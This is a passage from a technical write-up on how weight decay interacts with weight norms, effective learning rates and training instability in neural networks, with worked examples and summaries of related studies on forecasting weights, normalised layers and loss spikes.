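| Output | Margin growth per step at large m | Margin after 1,000 steps, η = 1 | After 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
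| One sigmoid score | η exp(−m) | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| Two softmax logits | 2η exp(−m) | 7.6 | 14.5 |
| Three softmax logits | 3η exp(−m) | 8.0 | 14.9 |

The three-class margin stays about log 3 ≈ 1.1 ahead of the sigmoid's, so the sigmoid needs three times as many steps to reach the same margin. This difference is far too small to explain why one network would need weight decay and the other would not.

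The growth under Adam described by Zhang and colleagues and by Fan and Szepesvári also occurs with a sigmoid. Their theorems assume a learning rate that falls towards zero, but KOMET keeps its learning rate at 0.1. Fan and Szepesvári list constant learning rates and neural networks among the open problems.

### Why the two-class networks may not have drifted

Separability is a simpler explanation, and the training accuracies support it. Each two-class data set had cycles in which the network misclassified some training examples. Such errors give the weights a finite optimum, which in the one-weight example is 2.9 if 5% of the labels are wrong and 5.3 if 0.5% are wrong. Large weights therefore shrink when the data return to these difficult phases. In data set A, boundary flips also limit weight growth, because a confident network has a very large loss when the boundary flips.

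Data sets D and F never had a training error in 400 cycles, so the data never limited weight growth. The comparison is confounded, because the three-class runs used decay and a training error can also mean that training stopped too soon. But it suggests a testable prediction. If separability is the cause, then without decay the softmax network should drift less on data set E, which has overlapping classes in many cycles, than on data set D.

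Early stopping could also have hidden the weight growth in the sigmoid networks, because in a single run it acts much like an L2 penalty. Wu and colleagues compare the weights from a stopped run with those from a matching penalty. For a broad class of convex losses, they prove that the ratio of the two norms is between 0.585 and 3.415 and that the angle between the weight vectors is at most 45 degrees. The one-weight example fits these bounds, since the weight reaches 6.9 after 1,000 steps with η = 1 and settles at 5.2 with the matching penalty, λ = 1/1,000.

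KOMET loses much of this protection because each cycle continues from the previous weights. Stopping after 200 steps in each of 300 cycles still adds up to 60,000 steps. The penalty between cycles slows growth, but sets no limit on it, because it punishes movement and not size. Suppose each cycle of the one-weight example starts from the last weight, w_prev, and fully minimises

log(1 + exp(−w)) + (0.0001/2)(w − w_prev)² + (λ/2)w²

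Starting from zero, the weight follows these paths:

| Cycle | λ = 0 | λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 11.2 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 13.8 | 5.2 |
| 400 | 15.2 | 5.2 |

With decay, the weight settles almost immediately at its usual fixed point, where the movement penalty is zero. Without decay, each cycle acts like one very large gradient step, and the weight again grows logarithmically.

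The measured drift was straighter than this model predicts. A line explains only about 70% of the variance in the model's λ = 0 path over its first 300 cycles, compared with the reported 99.5% for the measured drift. The difference may be due to Adam, which keeps its steps large as gradients shrink, combined with early stopping, which adds at least 50 epochs to every cycle. Alternatively, a long first cycle may have moved the weights far along the logarithmic curve, where it is nearly straight. Recording the number of optimiser steps in each cycle would help separate these explanations.

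### A control experiment

The cleanest control would train sigmoid and softmax outputs on the same two-class data. The experiment should vary:

- **The output:** one sigmoid score, or two softmax logits.
- **The overlap between classes:** data that are separable in every cycle, and data that never are.
- **Weight decay:** 0, 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01 for both outputs.
- **The length of a cycle:** a fixed number of steps, or early stopping.
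- **The treatment of the trend:** the standard fit, or removing the trend first.

Each combination of network and dataset needs several random seeds. If separability causes the drift, the sigmoid network should drift on separable data and the softmax network should stay bounded on overlapping data. If softmax causes it, only the softmax network should drift.

Unlike the single sigmoid score, softmax lets Adam shift all the logits equally. The three-class network has five directions that do this, one for each hidden unit and one for the biases. Drift along them could dominate the variance, so the experiment should record the class average of the output weights separately from the remainder.

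Accuracy alone is too lenient a measure of a weight forecast. On data set C, one bias had a forecast R² of −26,718, although the classifier's accuracy was 0.9948. (An R² of 1 is a perfect forecast, and 0 is no better than always predicting the mean.) Hoover and colleagues explain that small frequency errors put individual parameters out of phase, while parameters that move together still place the boundary correctly. But even a sine wave forecast with the opposite phase has an R² of only −3. Here the squared error was about 27,000 times the bias's own variance, so the bias either hardly moved or was far from its forecast value. The experiment should also compare the forecast loss, logits and weight norm with those of the retrained network.

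### What such small networks can show

KOMET works under unusually favourable conditions. It fits 300 snapshots of at most 27 parameters, on data with two input features and simple, mostly periodic drift. A large network has far more weights than snapshots, its data rarely repeat at regular intervals, and its labels are often noisy. Hoover and colleagues expect larger models to need a separate fit for each layer or another way to reduce the number of parameters, and they leave tests on real data to future work. The result does not establish that a weight decay coefficient of 0.001 is suitable in other settings, or that softmax networks in general need weight decay before a Koopman model can forecast their weights.

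Related work on real data suggests that some growth and decay in the weights' path is useful information. *FreKoo++* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also forecasts the weights of classifiers and regression models as their data change, using modes that can oscillate, grow or fade. On Yearbook, a set of dated school portraits, its error was 5.4%, compared with 8.6% for one fixed model trained on all past data. Forcing every mode to keep a constant size raised the error on a small synthetic data set from 1.3% to 9.7%, and also worsened forecasts on real data about cyclones and Twitter posts.

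They still penalise growing modes, because an error in such a mode's eigenvalue can make the forecast error grow exponentially with the horizon. Without growing modes, their bound on the forecast error rises only in proportion to the horizon. Removing the penalty raised the error on synthetic data from 1.3% to 2.5%. A good forecaster may therefore need to represent growth over the recorded cycles without extending it exponentially into the future.

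There is also evidence that repeated training makes weight growth a problem in larger networks, though for learning rather than forecasting. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2025) identifies unbounded weight growth as a main reason networks gradually lose their ability to learn new information. Its method scales the weights down at every step, which provably keeps them bounded. The method improved results on standard image-classification benchmarks, including in warm-start training, where a network continues from earlier weights, as in KOMET.

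## Setting weight decay for layers followed by normalisation

In an output layer, weight decay opposes a gradient that pushes the weights outward. When a normalisation layer follows the weights, the loss does not depend on their length, so the gradient is perpendicular to them. They grow only because each perpendicular step leaves them slightly further from zero. Weight decay balances this growth, and the balance matters mainly because it sets how fast the weights change direction.

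### The norm's recurrence

Let G be the typical length of the gradient when the weights w have norm 1 (strictly, its root mean square over random batches). Lengthening the weights shrinks the gradient in proportion, so at norm ‖w‖ the gradient has length G/‖w‖. A step of SGD with decay multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ and adds a perpendicular step of length ηG/‖w‖. By Pythagoras,

‖wₜ₊₁‖² = (1 − ηλ)²‖wₜ‖² + η²G²/‖wₜ‖²

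Squaring both sides removes the division. If ηλ is small and each step turns the weights only slightly, the remaining small terms are negligible, which leaves

‖wₜ₊₁‖⁴ ≈ (1 − 4ηλ)‖wₜ‖⁴ + 2η²G²

The fourth power of the norm therefore follows a linear rule with an offset, as long as G stays constant. Without decay, it rises by 2η²G² per step, so the norm grows like t to the power 1/4. With decay, the eigenvalue is 1 − 4ηλ, and the fourth power settles where the two terms balance:

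‖w‖⁴ = ηG²/(2λ)

Each step turns the weight vector by about ηG/‖w‖² radians, which is the step length divided by the weight norm. For SGD, the effective learning rate is η/‖w‖². Substituting the equilibrium norm cancels G, so the weight vector turns by about √(2ηλ) radians per step.

With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the turn is 0.01 radians, or about 0.6 degrees, and the relaxation time is 1/(4ηλ) = 5,000 steps. The table is for weights that start at norm 1 with G = 1.

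| Step | Norm without decay | Turn per step | Norm with decay | Turn per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.14 | 0.022 | 2.09 | 0.023 |
| 5,000 | 3.17 | 0.010 | 2.82 | 0.013 |
| 20,000 | 4.47 | 0.005 | 3.15 | 0.010 |
| 100,000 | 6.69 | 0.002 | 3.16 | 0.010 |
| 1,000,000 | 11.89 | 0.0007 | 3.16 | 0.010 |

Without weight decay, learning slows down even if the learning rate η is constant. Once the weights have grown well past their starting length, step t rotates them by an angle of about 1/√(2t), which does not depend on η. A larger learning rate makes the steps longer, but it also makes the weights longer, and the two effects cancel.

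The starting norm matters more if it is too large than if it is too small. In this example, weights that start at norm 30 need about 45,000 steps to shrink to 3.8, and at first they turn by only 0.0001 radians per step. Weights that start too small grow quickly because their gradients are large.

### A steady norm with a moving direction

At the equilibrium norm, the weights are in a steady state in which the growth and shrinkage of their length cancel on average. The weights still turn by 0.01 radians per step, so this is not a fixed point, where every weight would stop changing.

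How far the direction of the weights drifts depends on the gradients. If they are pure noise, each step turns the weights in a random perpendicular direction, and the average cosine between the weights now and k steps later is about (1 − ηλ)ᵏ. In the example, the cosine falls to 0.37 after 20,000 steps, an angle of 68 degrees, while the norm is nearly unchanged. Real gradients also have a consistent part, which can keep the direction fluctuating around a good solution.

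With pure noise, the best linear forecast of the weights multiplies each one by 1 − ηλ per step, so the forecast shrinks to zero. After 100,000 steps, the forecast norm in the example is about 0.02, while the true norm is still 3.16. The forecast is an average over many possible runs, whose weights point in different directions and cancel, so its norm is much smaller than that of any single run.

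The balance also fails if the training loss stops producing a gradient. Decay then keeps shortening the weights without changing their direction, as Li (2026) points out in *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers*. The shrinking norm can eventually make training unstable, which the next section covers.

To account for momentum, *Rotational Equilibrium* (Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi, 2024) adds up everything that one gradient contributes to later steps and treats the total as a single perpendicular step. For SGD with momentum coefficient β and an L2 penalty, the fourth power of the norm becomes ηG²/(2λ(1 − β)), and the turn per step becomes √(2ηλ/(1 + β)). With β = 0.9, the norm in the example rises from 3.16 to 5.62 and the turn per step falls from 0.01 to 0.007. The relaxation time falls from 5,000 steps to 500 because momentum amplifies the penalty along with the gradient.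 Each step turns the weights less, but successive steps point in similar directions, so the weights travel further over many steps.

### The Adam version

Adam normalises its steps, so lengthening the weights does not make the steps shorter. If each of C weights receives a normalised update of typical size 1, the squared norm follows

‖wₜ₊₁‖² ≈ (1 − 2ηλ)‖wₜ‖² + η²C

Under AdamW, the norm grows like √t without decay, faster than under SGD. With decay, the squared norm settles at ηC/(2λ), so a typical weight has size √(η/(2λ)), and the relaxation time is 1/(2ηλ). The effective learning rate is η/‖w‖, rather than η/‖w‖² as under SGD.

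With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, a typical weight settles at 0.07 and the relaxation time is 5,000 steps. Without decay, a typical weight would reach 0.3 after 100,000 steps and 1 after a million. With noisy gradients, a typical weight therefore stays at less than a hundredth of the limit of 1/λ = 10 that Xie and Li proved for AdamW.

| Optimiser | Equilibrium norm | Turn per step | Relaxation time |
|---|---|---|---|
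| SGD with momentum and an L2 penalty | (ηG²/(2λ(1 − β)))^(1/4) | √(2ηλ/(1 + β)) | (1 − β)/(4ηλ) |
| AdamW | √(ηC/(2λ)) | √(2ηλ(1 − β)/(1 + β)) | 1/(2ηλ) |

For AdamW, β is the coefficient of the running average of gradients, usually 0.9. With that value, the turn in the example is 0.003 radians, compared with 0.014 without momentum.

Neither turn depends on the size of the gradient or the number of weights, so at equilibrium every scale-invariant layer turns at the same rate. Under Adam with an L2 penalty, the turn is instead inversely proportional to the cube root of the gradient's size, so a neuron with gradients eight times as large turns half as fast. Kosson and colleagues argue that balanced turning partly explains why AdamW outperforms Adam with an L2 penalty.

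Their derivation treats training as a random walk in which the noise from random batches dominates the gradient. They do not claim to have a complete theory of training, but report that the predictions match measurements on various networks.

### Evidence from training runs

The balance is an old result for image networks. According to *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (Defazio, 2025), van Laarhoven derived in 2017 that the weight norm under SGD scales like (η/λ)^(1/4). Wan and others named the resulting motion "Spherical Motion Dynamics" in 2021. Most of this early work concerned plain SGD.

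The theory predicts that the gradient norm divided by the weight norm settles at √(2λ/η) in every normalised layer. Defazio tested this on ResNet-50, an image classifier with batch normalisation, trained on ImageNet for 100 epochs with η = 0.1, λ = 0.0001 and no momentum, which gives a predicted ratio of 0.045. The layers' ratios started at different values, quickly converged to the predicted one and stayed there.

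Language models are a harder test because most of their matrices are not exactly scale-invariant. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning via Trajectory Invariance Principle*, trained models with 164 million parameters using AdamW, on a grid of five learning rates and five decay coefficients. Early in training, runs with the same learning rate had nearly the same loss curve regardless of decay. Later, the loss depended only on the product ηλ. For example, a run with η = 0.0005 and λ = 0.4 matched one with η = 0.004 and λ = 0.05.

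This matches the recurrence, in which the norm at first depends on its starting value and then reaches an equilibrium where the turn depends only on ηλ. The timing also fits, since the change depended on the number of steps rather than the amount of text. With batches 16 times as large, 100 billion tokens amounted to only about 12,500 steps, and the loss curves still depended on the learning rate alone. Starting with small batches and switching to large ones partway through restored the dependence on ηλ. Runs with a smaller ηλ, which take longer to reach equilibrium, also matched each other slightly less well.

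Practitioners often tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one. A common recipe for this, μP, divides Adam's learning rate for the hidden matrices by m when the model becomes m times as wide. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) found in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* that μP transferred the best learning rate well only if they also multiplied the weight decay λ by m, which keeps ηλ constant.

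Their explanation is that μP assumes a layer's updates line up with its inputs equally well at every width, while its weights line up less well in wider layers. An update of a given relative size (the size of the update divided by the size of the weights) would then change a wider layer's output more, so μP lowers the learning rate. In models that used the LLaMA architecture, however, the ratio of the two alignments soon fell to about 1 at every width. For the rest of the run, models of different widths needed the same relative update, which holding ηλ constant provides. If λ stayed the same while μP lowered η, the weights of a model four times as wide would turn half as fast at equilibrium.

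They also tested μP without decay and found that learning rates transferred moderately well. The recurrence explains why: without decay, the relative update eventually stops depending on the learning rate. The relative update also keeps shrinking and can't be controlled through λ, which they suggest contributes to the worse performance.

*Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined the weight matrices of language models of width 512, trained with AdamW and a constant learning rate after warm-up. The singular values of each matrix scaled together as √(η/λ), and the shape of the spectrum hardly changed. This agrees with the norm formula and also shows that η and λ mostly set the overall size of a matrix rather than its structure.

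Fan and colleagues nevertheless recommend a different rule for wider models. The largest singular value grew like √(η/λ) times the width to the power 0.75. If η falls in proportion to the width, keeping this value constant requires λ to grow like the square root of the width. For a model four times as wide, their rule doubles λ, while holding ηλ constant quadruples it. Their rule keeps the size of a layer's output constant, whereas holding ηλ constant keeps the turn constant. For exactly scale-invariant weights, the size of the output before normalisation makes no difference, so the turn is the better target. For matrices that add their output to a residual stream, both quantities matter, and the two studies do not show which matters more.

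### Matching the effective learning rate

All these studies compare runs at or near equilibrium. A stronger test is to change the norm and the learning rate together throughout a run. Liu and colleagues trained language models with four learning-rate schedules: rising, flat, then falling; only rising; only falling; and oscillating. At every step, they set the norm of each matrix so that η/‖W‖ was the same in all four runs.

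The loss curves nearly coincided across 26 comparisons, which covered models of 100 million to a billion parameters and three optimisers. The median difference in loss was 0.0025, and every difference was below 0.005. Changing only the random starting weights moved the loss by 0.011 on average, and changing only the data order moved it by 0.016.

Scale invariance alone cannot explain the match. In a model with 124 million parameters, the average difference was 0.0023. Removing query-key normalisation raised it to 0.0052, as expected, since this makes the model more sensitive to scale. But also fixing the learned gains in the normalisation layers, which makes the model less sensitive to scale, raised it to 0.018. A plausible reason is that trainable gains let the network compensate for an imposed change in norm, but Liu and colleagues leave the mechanism open. Faster changes in the learning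 rate and norm also worsened the match, with the difference rising from 0.0028 at two oscillations per run to 0.0075 at 32.

They then let the norms evolve freely and changed only the learning rate. A run without decay had a clearly different loss curve from a run with λ = 0.1. When they adjusted the learning rate of the run without decay at every step to match the other run's effective learning rate, the average difference between the curves fell to 0.0048. Decay therefore affected the training loss almost entirely through the effective learning rate.

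This also explains why a run with decay often has a higher loss than one without it at first, but a lower loss late in training. Decay limits the growth of the norm, which keeps the effective learning rate higher. The model learns faster, but each step also adds more noise to the weights, which hides the progress. When the learning rate falls near the end, the noise fades and the loss drops below that of the run without decay.

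The loss curve therefore provides little information about the weights. Two runs can have the same loss at every step while their weight norms follow entirely different paths, and their parameters, internal representations and performance on later tasks may also differ. Forecasting the weights requires knowing the norm, the learning rate and the decay.

### When the learning rate falls

Most schedules lower the learning rate η during training, which lowers the equilibrium norm if λ is fixed. The scaled decay that Defazio proposed and Apte used a year later lowers λ in proportion to η, so η/λ and the equilibrium norm stay constant. The table gives the equilibrium values under both rules for the SGD example after the learning rate has fallen tenfold.

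| | η = 0.1 | η = 0.01, constant decay | η = 0.01, scaled decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ in effect | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.00005 |
| Weight norm | 3.16 | 1.78 | 3.16 |
| Gradient norm | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Turn per step | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Relaxation time | 5,000 steps | 50,000 steps | 500,000 steps |

With constant decay, the weights shrink and their gradients grow in proportion. Defazio proposed this as the reason the gradient norm rises sharply near the end of long language-model runs. In one run of a 120-million-parameter model, the norm more than doubled. Near the end of a schedule that lowers the learning rate to zero, the equilibrium also moves faster than the weights can follow, because the relaxation time is inversely proportional to the learning rate. The measured gradient-to-weight ratios in ResNet-50 followed the formula for most of the run and then fell behind it.

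In the language model, trained on 200 billion tokens, scaled decay removed most of the rise, steadied the weight norm and lowered the loss throughout. Defazio tuned the learning rate separately for each rule, so the comparison is reasonably fair. In ResNet-50, scaled decay removed the sharp rise at the end, but the gradient norm still drifted slowly upward for the whole run, which the theory does not explain.

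Apte measured weight sizes in runs with Muon. In the largest model, with 932 million parameters, the typical weight size under constant decay fell by about 60% from its peak. Under scaled decay it stayed nearly flat after settling and ended about five times as large as under constant decay. Apte also reports that Thinking Machines Lab used a decay step proportional to η² when training its large model Inkling and found that the overall size of the weights stayed stable across runs of different lengths.

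Under scaled decay, the equilibrium norm has stopped moving, but decay has also become very weak, so either could explain a flat norm. At the final learning rate of that run, the relaxation time was about 100,000 steps, over a quarter of the run's 376,000 steps. By then, the norm would have stayed nearly flat even if its equilibrium had moved a little.

Scaled decay also changes the effective learning rate. In the table, a tenfold drop in η reduces the turn by a factor of 3.2 under constant decay and 10 under scaled decay. Some of the benefit may come from this steeper fall. Liu and colleagues found a similar benefit when they set the norm directly. They copied the norm of a run with λ = 0.3 early on, then let it grow faster late in training, which lowered the effective learning rate. With the same learning-rate schedule, the final loss was lower than with ordinary decay. If scaled decay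 helps in this way, a better learning-rate schedule with constant decay might do as well. Apte used the same schedule for both rules, so the 30% reduction in steps does not rule this out.

Scaled decay does not always help, either. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* compared AdamW with the scaled version on a small vision transformer trained on ImageNet, with three seeds per setting. Accuracies were 76.9% and 77.0%, respectively, after 90 epochs, and both were 79.7% after 300. Scaled decay kept the weight and gradient norms steadier without improving learning.

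### Does the gradient have to be perpendicular?

The same work presents evidence against the role of the perpendicular step. It modified AdamW so that only the part of each update along the weights changes their length, which removes the small lengthening caused by the perpendicular part. If that lengthening drove the balance, removing it should make the norm fall sharply. On the vision transformer, the weight norm and gradient norm hardly changed, and accuracy went from 77.45% to 77.15%.

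The result is weaker evidence against the random-walk account than it appears. With momentum, each update repeats part of the previous updates, which the weights already contain, so it points slightly outward on average even if every gradient is perpendicular to the weights. In the random-walk model, the part of each step perpendicular to the weights supplies only a fraction (1 − β)/(1 + β) of the growth in the squared norm. For β = 0.9, that is about 5%, and removing it should lower the norm by less than 3%. The theory therefore also predicts that the modified optimiser will have only a small effect on the norm. Since the norm stayed almost the same, so did the rate of turning, and the experiment does not test whether balanced turning matters.

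Apte measured this outward lean under Muon. In layers that feed a normalisation layer, the gradients were perpendicular to the weights, as the theory requires, but the momentum and the updates were not. The lean has a large effect on the norm. As the learning rate goes to zero, the formula for scaled decay predicts a typical weight size of 0.20 if it includes the lean and 0.03 if it doesn't. The run ended at 0.16.

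The derivation of the equilibrium norm in *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* is better supported. It assumes only that updates eventually become independent of the weights, and it requires neither a normalisation layer nor a particular optimiser. In a simulation with a cosine schedule, the norm of weights that received only random noise and decay fell late in the schedule, as it does in real networks. The derivation also leads to the same remedy, which is to set λ proportional to the learning rate.

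An equilibrium norm therefore does not prove that weights are scale-invariant. The scaling with √(η/λ) that Fan and colleagues measured in transformer matrices could arise from noisy updates alone. Only the rescaling audit can show whether doubling the matrix changes the output. The independence assumption also fails for an output layer that grows because its gradient keeps pointing the same way, so *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* left the output layer's decay uncorrected in its tests. In a language model with 124 million parameters, the output layer's norm was stable under either rule, while scaled decay made the other layers' norms more stable and lowered the validation loss slightly, from 2.846 to 2.838.

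### Fixing the norm by projection

One can also skip the balance and set the norm directly. Hyperball, a method that Liu and colleagues tested, rescales every matrix to a chosen norm R after each step. It also rescales the optimiser's update U to norm R before multiplying it by the learning rate:

W ← Norm_R(W − η Norm_R(U))

where Norm_R rescales a matrix to norm R. An update of length ηR at distance R from zero turns the matrix by about η radians if it is perpendicular. The learning rate is then the turn per step. To reproduce the turn in the SGD example, one would set it to 0.01.

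| | Constant decay | Scaled decay | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | Moves towards a changing equilibrium | Moves towards a constant equilibrium | Constant |
| Turn when η falls tenfold | Falls 3.2 times | Falls 10 times | Falls 10 times |
| Time to correct a wrong norm | 1/(4ηλ) steps for SGD, 1/(2ηλ) for AdamW | The same formulas, with the scaled λ | One step |

The table's entries for decay assume the norm has time to follow its equilibrium. Projection sets the norm directly, so the starting norm doesn't matter and a change in the learning-rate schedule affects the turn immediately. In a linear analysis, projection also removes the norm's slow eigenvalue. The direction still moves, so projection alone does not create a fixed point.

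Runs with decay and runs with projection can have nearly the same loss when their effective learning rates match. Liu and colleagues trained one model with Muon and Hyperball, then trained it with Muon and ordinary decay, adjusting the learning rate so that the effective learning rate matched that of the first run. After a brief disturbance at the start, the average difference in loss was 0.0012. They also fitted a formula for the loss curve to four runs without projection and used it, without refitting, to predict the loss in two runs with projection. The typical error was 0.02 when the formula used the effective learning rate and 0.25 when it used the ordinary learning rate.

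Kosson and colleagues tested a related idea in 2024, using optimisers that directly control how far the weights turn on average. These optimisers kept the benefits of decay and needed much less learning-rate warm-up, the gradual increase of the learning rate at the start of training. The reduced need for warm-up makes sense because, in ordinary training, the size of the first turns depends on the arbitrary starting norm. In the table of the SGD example, the first step turns the weights ten times as far as a step at equilibrium.

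Projection is safest for weights that are exactly scale-invariant, because the choice of R then doesn't affect what the network can compute. For other matrices, R limits how much a layer can contribute. Projecting an output layer caps the model's confidence, as weight decay does, but by fixing the norm instead of penalising it.

### Choosing a value

For scale-invariant weights, the product ηλ sets both the turn and the relaxation time, so choosing λ amounts to choosing ηλ. Under SGD without momentum, a turn of δ radians per step implies a relaxation time of 1/(2δ²) steps, so smaller turns, which make learning slower and more precise, also slow the approach to equilibrium. A turn of 0.01 gives a relaxation time of 5,000 steps, and a turn of 0.003 gives about 56,000.

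For the norm to settle before training ends, λ must be above a lower limit that depends on the length of the run. If training lasts 100,000 steps at a constant learning rate and the norm is given three relaxation times to settle, SGD with η = 0.1 needs λ ≥ 0.000075, and AdamW with η = 0.001 needs λ ≥ 0.015. If the learning rate falls during training, the relaxation time must be short compared with the time over which the learning rate changes, or the norm will lag behind its equilibrium value.

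The noise from large turns limits how large ηλ can usefully be. In Li and colleagues' runs with a constant learning rate, the loss levelled off at a value that follows 1.96 + 9.26(ηλ)^0.46. The exponent is close to 0.5, so the excess loss is nearly proportional to the turn per step. By this formula, raising ηλ from 0.00001 to 0.0001 raises the final loss by about 0.09. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training removes some of this increase, so a fairly large ηλ can still be a good choice early on.

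In long runs with small batches, tuning the learning rate η and the weight decay λ separately wastes effort. Li and colleagues suggest fixing η and tuning only λ. This advice fails when the run is so short that the weight norm still depends on its initial value, and their experiments suggest that 10,000 steps can be too short at common settings. In such a run, η and the initial norm matter more than λ.

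## Recognising instability caused by weight decay

Weight decay can shrink scale-invariant weights without changing the network's predictions, but the loss curves more sharply around smaller weights. If the weights become small enough, gradient descent overshoots, and a loss that was close to zero can jump.

### The limit at 2/η

As the single-weight example in the first section showed, deviations from a minimum grow once the curvature exceeds 2/η. In a quadratic loss they would grow for ever, but neural networks usually behave differently. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) measured the sharpness during full-batch training on three architectures. The sharpness tended to rise until it reached 2/η and then stayed around that value. The loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer periods. This regime is now known as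 the edge of stability.

A loss with two variables shows how this can happen:

L = (2/η + y)x²/2 − αy

Here x is the position along the sharpest direction, and the curvature in that direction is 2/η + y, so y measures how far the sharpness is above the limit. The term −αy, with α > 0, makes training raise the sharpness. One step of gradient descent gives

x ← −(1 + ηy)x
y ← y + η(α − x²/2)

While y is negative, x shrinks and y rises. Once y is positive, x changes sign at every step and grows in magnitude. When x² exceeds 2α, y falls again and the sharpness drops back below the limit. The oscillation in x therefore keeps the sharpness near 2/η.

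Crossing the limit may not raise the loss at once, because the gradient may point mostly along flatter directions. To second order, a step changes the loss by −η‖g‖²(1 − ηκ/2), where g is the gradient and κ is the curvature along it. The loss rises only if κ exceeds 2/η, and κ is at most the sharpness.

### The critical norm

The Hessian of scale-invariant weights grows like 1/‖w‖² as the weights shrink. The product ρ of their sharpness and their squared norm therefore depends only on their direction. It equals the sharpness they would have at norm 1. At norm ‖w‖ the sharpness is ρ/‖w‖², and requiring it to be at most 2/η gives

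‖w‖ ≥ √(ηρ/2)

*Weight-norm Criticality* derives this boundary for each scale-invariant layer separately, using only that layer's block of the Hessian. Suppose η = 0.1 and a layer has sharpness 8 at norm 10. Then ρ is 800 and the critical norm is 6.3. With λ = 0.0005 and a negligible gradient, decay alone shrinks the weights from norm 10 to 6.3 in about 9,200 steps.

Replacing the sharpness in ρ with the curvature along the gradient gives the spike norm, which is lower than the critical norm and below which a step should raise the loss. If that curvature is a quarter of the sharpness, the spike norm is half the critical norm, or 3.2 here.

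If any one layer falls below its critical norm, the sharpness of the whole network exceeds 2/η. The network can still be unstable when every layer is above its critical norm, because the sharpest direction may combine several layers or involve weights that are not scale-invariant.

### Tests on networks with and without normalisation

The cleanest comparison used small image classifiers on MNIST, with four hidden layers of 512 units, a learning rate of 0.003 and decay coefficients from 0 to 0.03. Stronger decay produced more pronounced loss spikes in networks with batch or layer normalisation, but the same coefficients produced no spikes in networks without it. A ResNet-50 trained with SGD on the image dataset CIFAR-100 also had more spikes as decay increased. When the researchers manually shrank only its scale-invariant weights, the sharpness rose quickly, as the scaling rule requires.

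They then compared spikes with the predicted boundary, using 100 random seeds per setting. Of 615 instabilities, 606 followed a crossing of the spike norm, and no crossing was a false alarm. This agreement is less surprising if ρ comes from the current weights, because a norm below the boundary is then equivalent to the layer's curvature exceeding 2/η, and by the expansion above the loss should then rise. In their plots, they also discarded crossings that lasted fewer than 200 iterations. If they did the same for the count, they removed the crossings most likely to be false alarms.

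Removing weight decay gives better evidence that it causes the instability. In an experiment on a small normalised network, applying decay only to the output layer eliminated the pronounced spikes, even with a large learning rate and strong decay. The final sharpness also no longer rose clearly with the decay coefficient.

The largest test was a LLaMA-style transformer with 187 million parameters, trained with AdamW on 100 billion tokens. Spikes became more frequent as the decay coefficient increased from 0 to 0.5 to 1. Both nonzero values are much larger than the 0.1 used in several of the language-model runs described earlier, so the experiment provides little evidence about ordinary settings. At a coefficient of 1 and the peak learning rate of 0.001, the AdamW formula for scale-invariant weights gives an equilibrium turn of 0.01 radians per step, about three times the turn at 0.1.

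Excluding the feedforward matrices from decay reduced the spikes and lowered the training loss throughout. The researchers chose these matrices because the sharpest direction lay mostly in the feedforward blocks of a smaller, four-layer transformer. But feedforward matrices in a pre-norm transformer are not scale-invariant, and the 2/η limit applies to gradient descent, whereas Adam has a different limit because it rescales each coordinate. The researchers therefore do not claim that their boundary describes transformers. On a toy task, stronger decay gave more spikes with each of five kinds of normalisation, which supports the general pattern but does not establish the mechanism.

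### Collapses that repeat

Decay does not always end in a single spike. Lobacheva, Kodryan and colleagues (2021), in *On the Periodic Behavior of Neural Network Training*, trained image networks for 1,000 epochs and found that the loss fell, jumped and fell again at regular intervals. They had made every trained weight scale-invariant and used SGD with a constant learning rate. Each period had three phases:

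1. The loss is high, so gradients are large. They lengthen the weights faster than decay shrinks them, and the effective learning rate falls.
2. The network fits nearly all its training data and the gradients become small. Decay wins, the weights shrink and the effective learning rate rises.
3. The steps become so large that training leaves the low-loss region. The loss and its gradients rise first, and the norm follows. The longer weights take smaller steps, which stops the divergence.

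The same cycle appears in a function of two variables, x²/(x²+y²), which is lowest wherever x = 0. Its sharpness at norm 1 is 2, so with η = 1 the critical norm is 1. Lobacheva and colleagues started gradient descent at (0.01, 1) with λ = 0.01. Working through their update rule gives these values:

| Step | x | Weight norm | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 1.00 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | −0.015 | 0.95 | 0.0003 |
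| 10 | 0.055 | 0.92 | 0.0036 |
| 14 | 0.164 | 0.99 | 0.028 |
| 18 | 0.072 | 1.09 | 0.0044 |
| 23 | −0.016 | 1.05 | 0.0002 |
| 28 | 0.010 | 1.00 | 0.0001 |

When the weight norm is below 1, x alternates in sign and grows. The growing gradient eventually pushes the norm above 1, x shrinks, and decay starts the next cycle by shrinking the weights again. Without decay, the same function converges.

The networks' periods are much longer. With η = 0.01, λ = 0.001 and 391 steps per epoch, decay alone takes 177 epochs to halve the norm. One such run first became unstable around epoch 200. When Lobacheva and colleagues fixed the norm from epoch 150 onward, the network did not collapse. When they fixed it at epoch 180, the loss rose once, recovered and then stayed low. Neither the data nor the learning rate had changed, so they alone cannot have caused the instability.

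The cycles were shorter at larger values of ηλ. With λ = 0.001, the small convolutional network cycled at learning rates from 0.003 to 0.3. At a learning rate of 0.001, the run ended before the weights had shrunk enough, and at a learning rate of 1, the loss never became low. Momentum, Adam, layer normalisation and trainable output layers did not remove the cycles, although fewer hyperparameter values produced them in realistic settings.

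After a collapse, the weights do not return to where they were. On CIFAR-10, the similarity between checkpoints from different periods fell quickly, and averaging the predictions of two such checkpoints soon worked as well as averaging those of two independently trained networks. A forecast of the weights made during the second phase would therefore be wrong about both their norm and their direction after the next jump.

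### Three regimes and falling spherical sharpness

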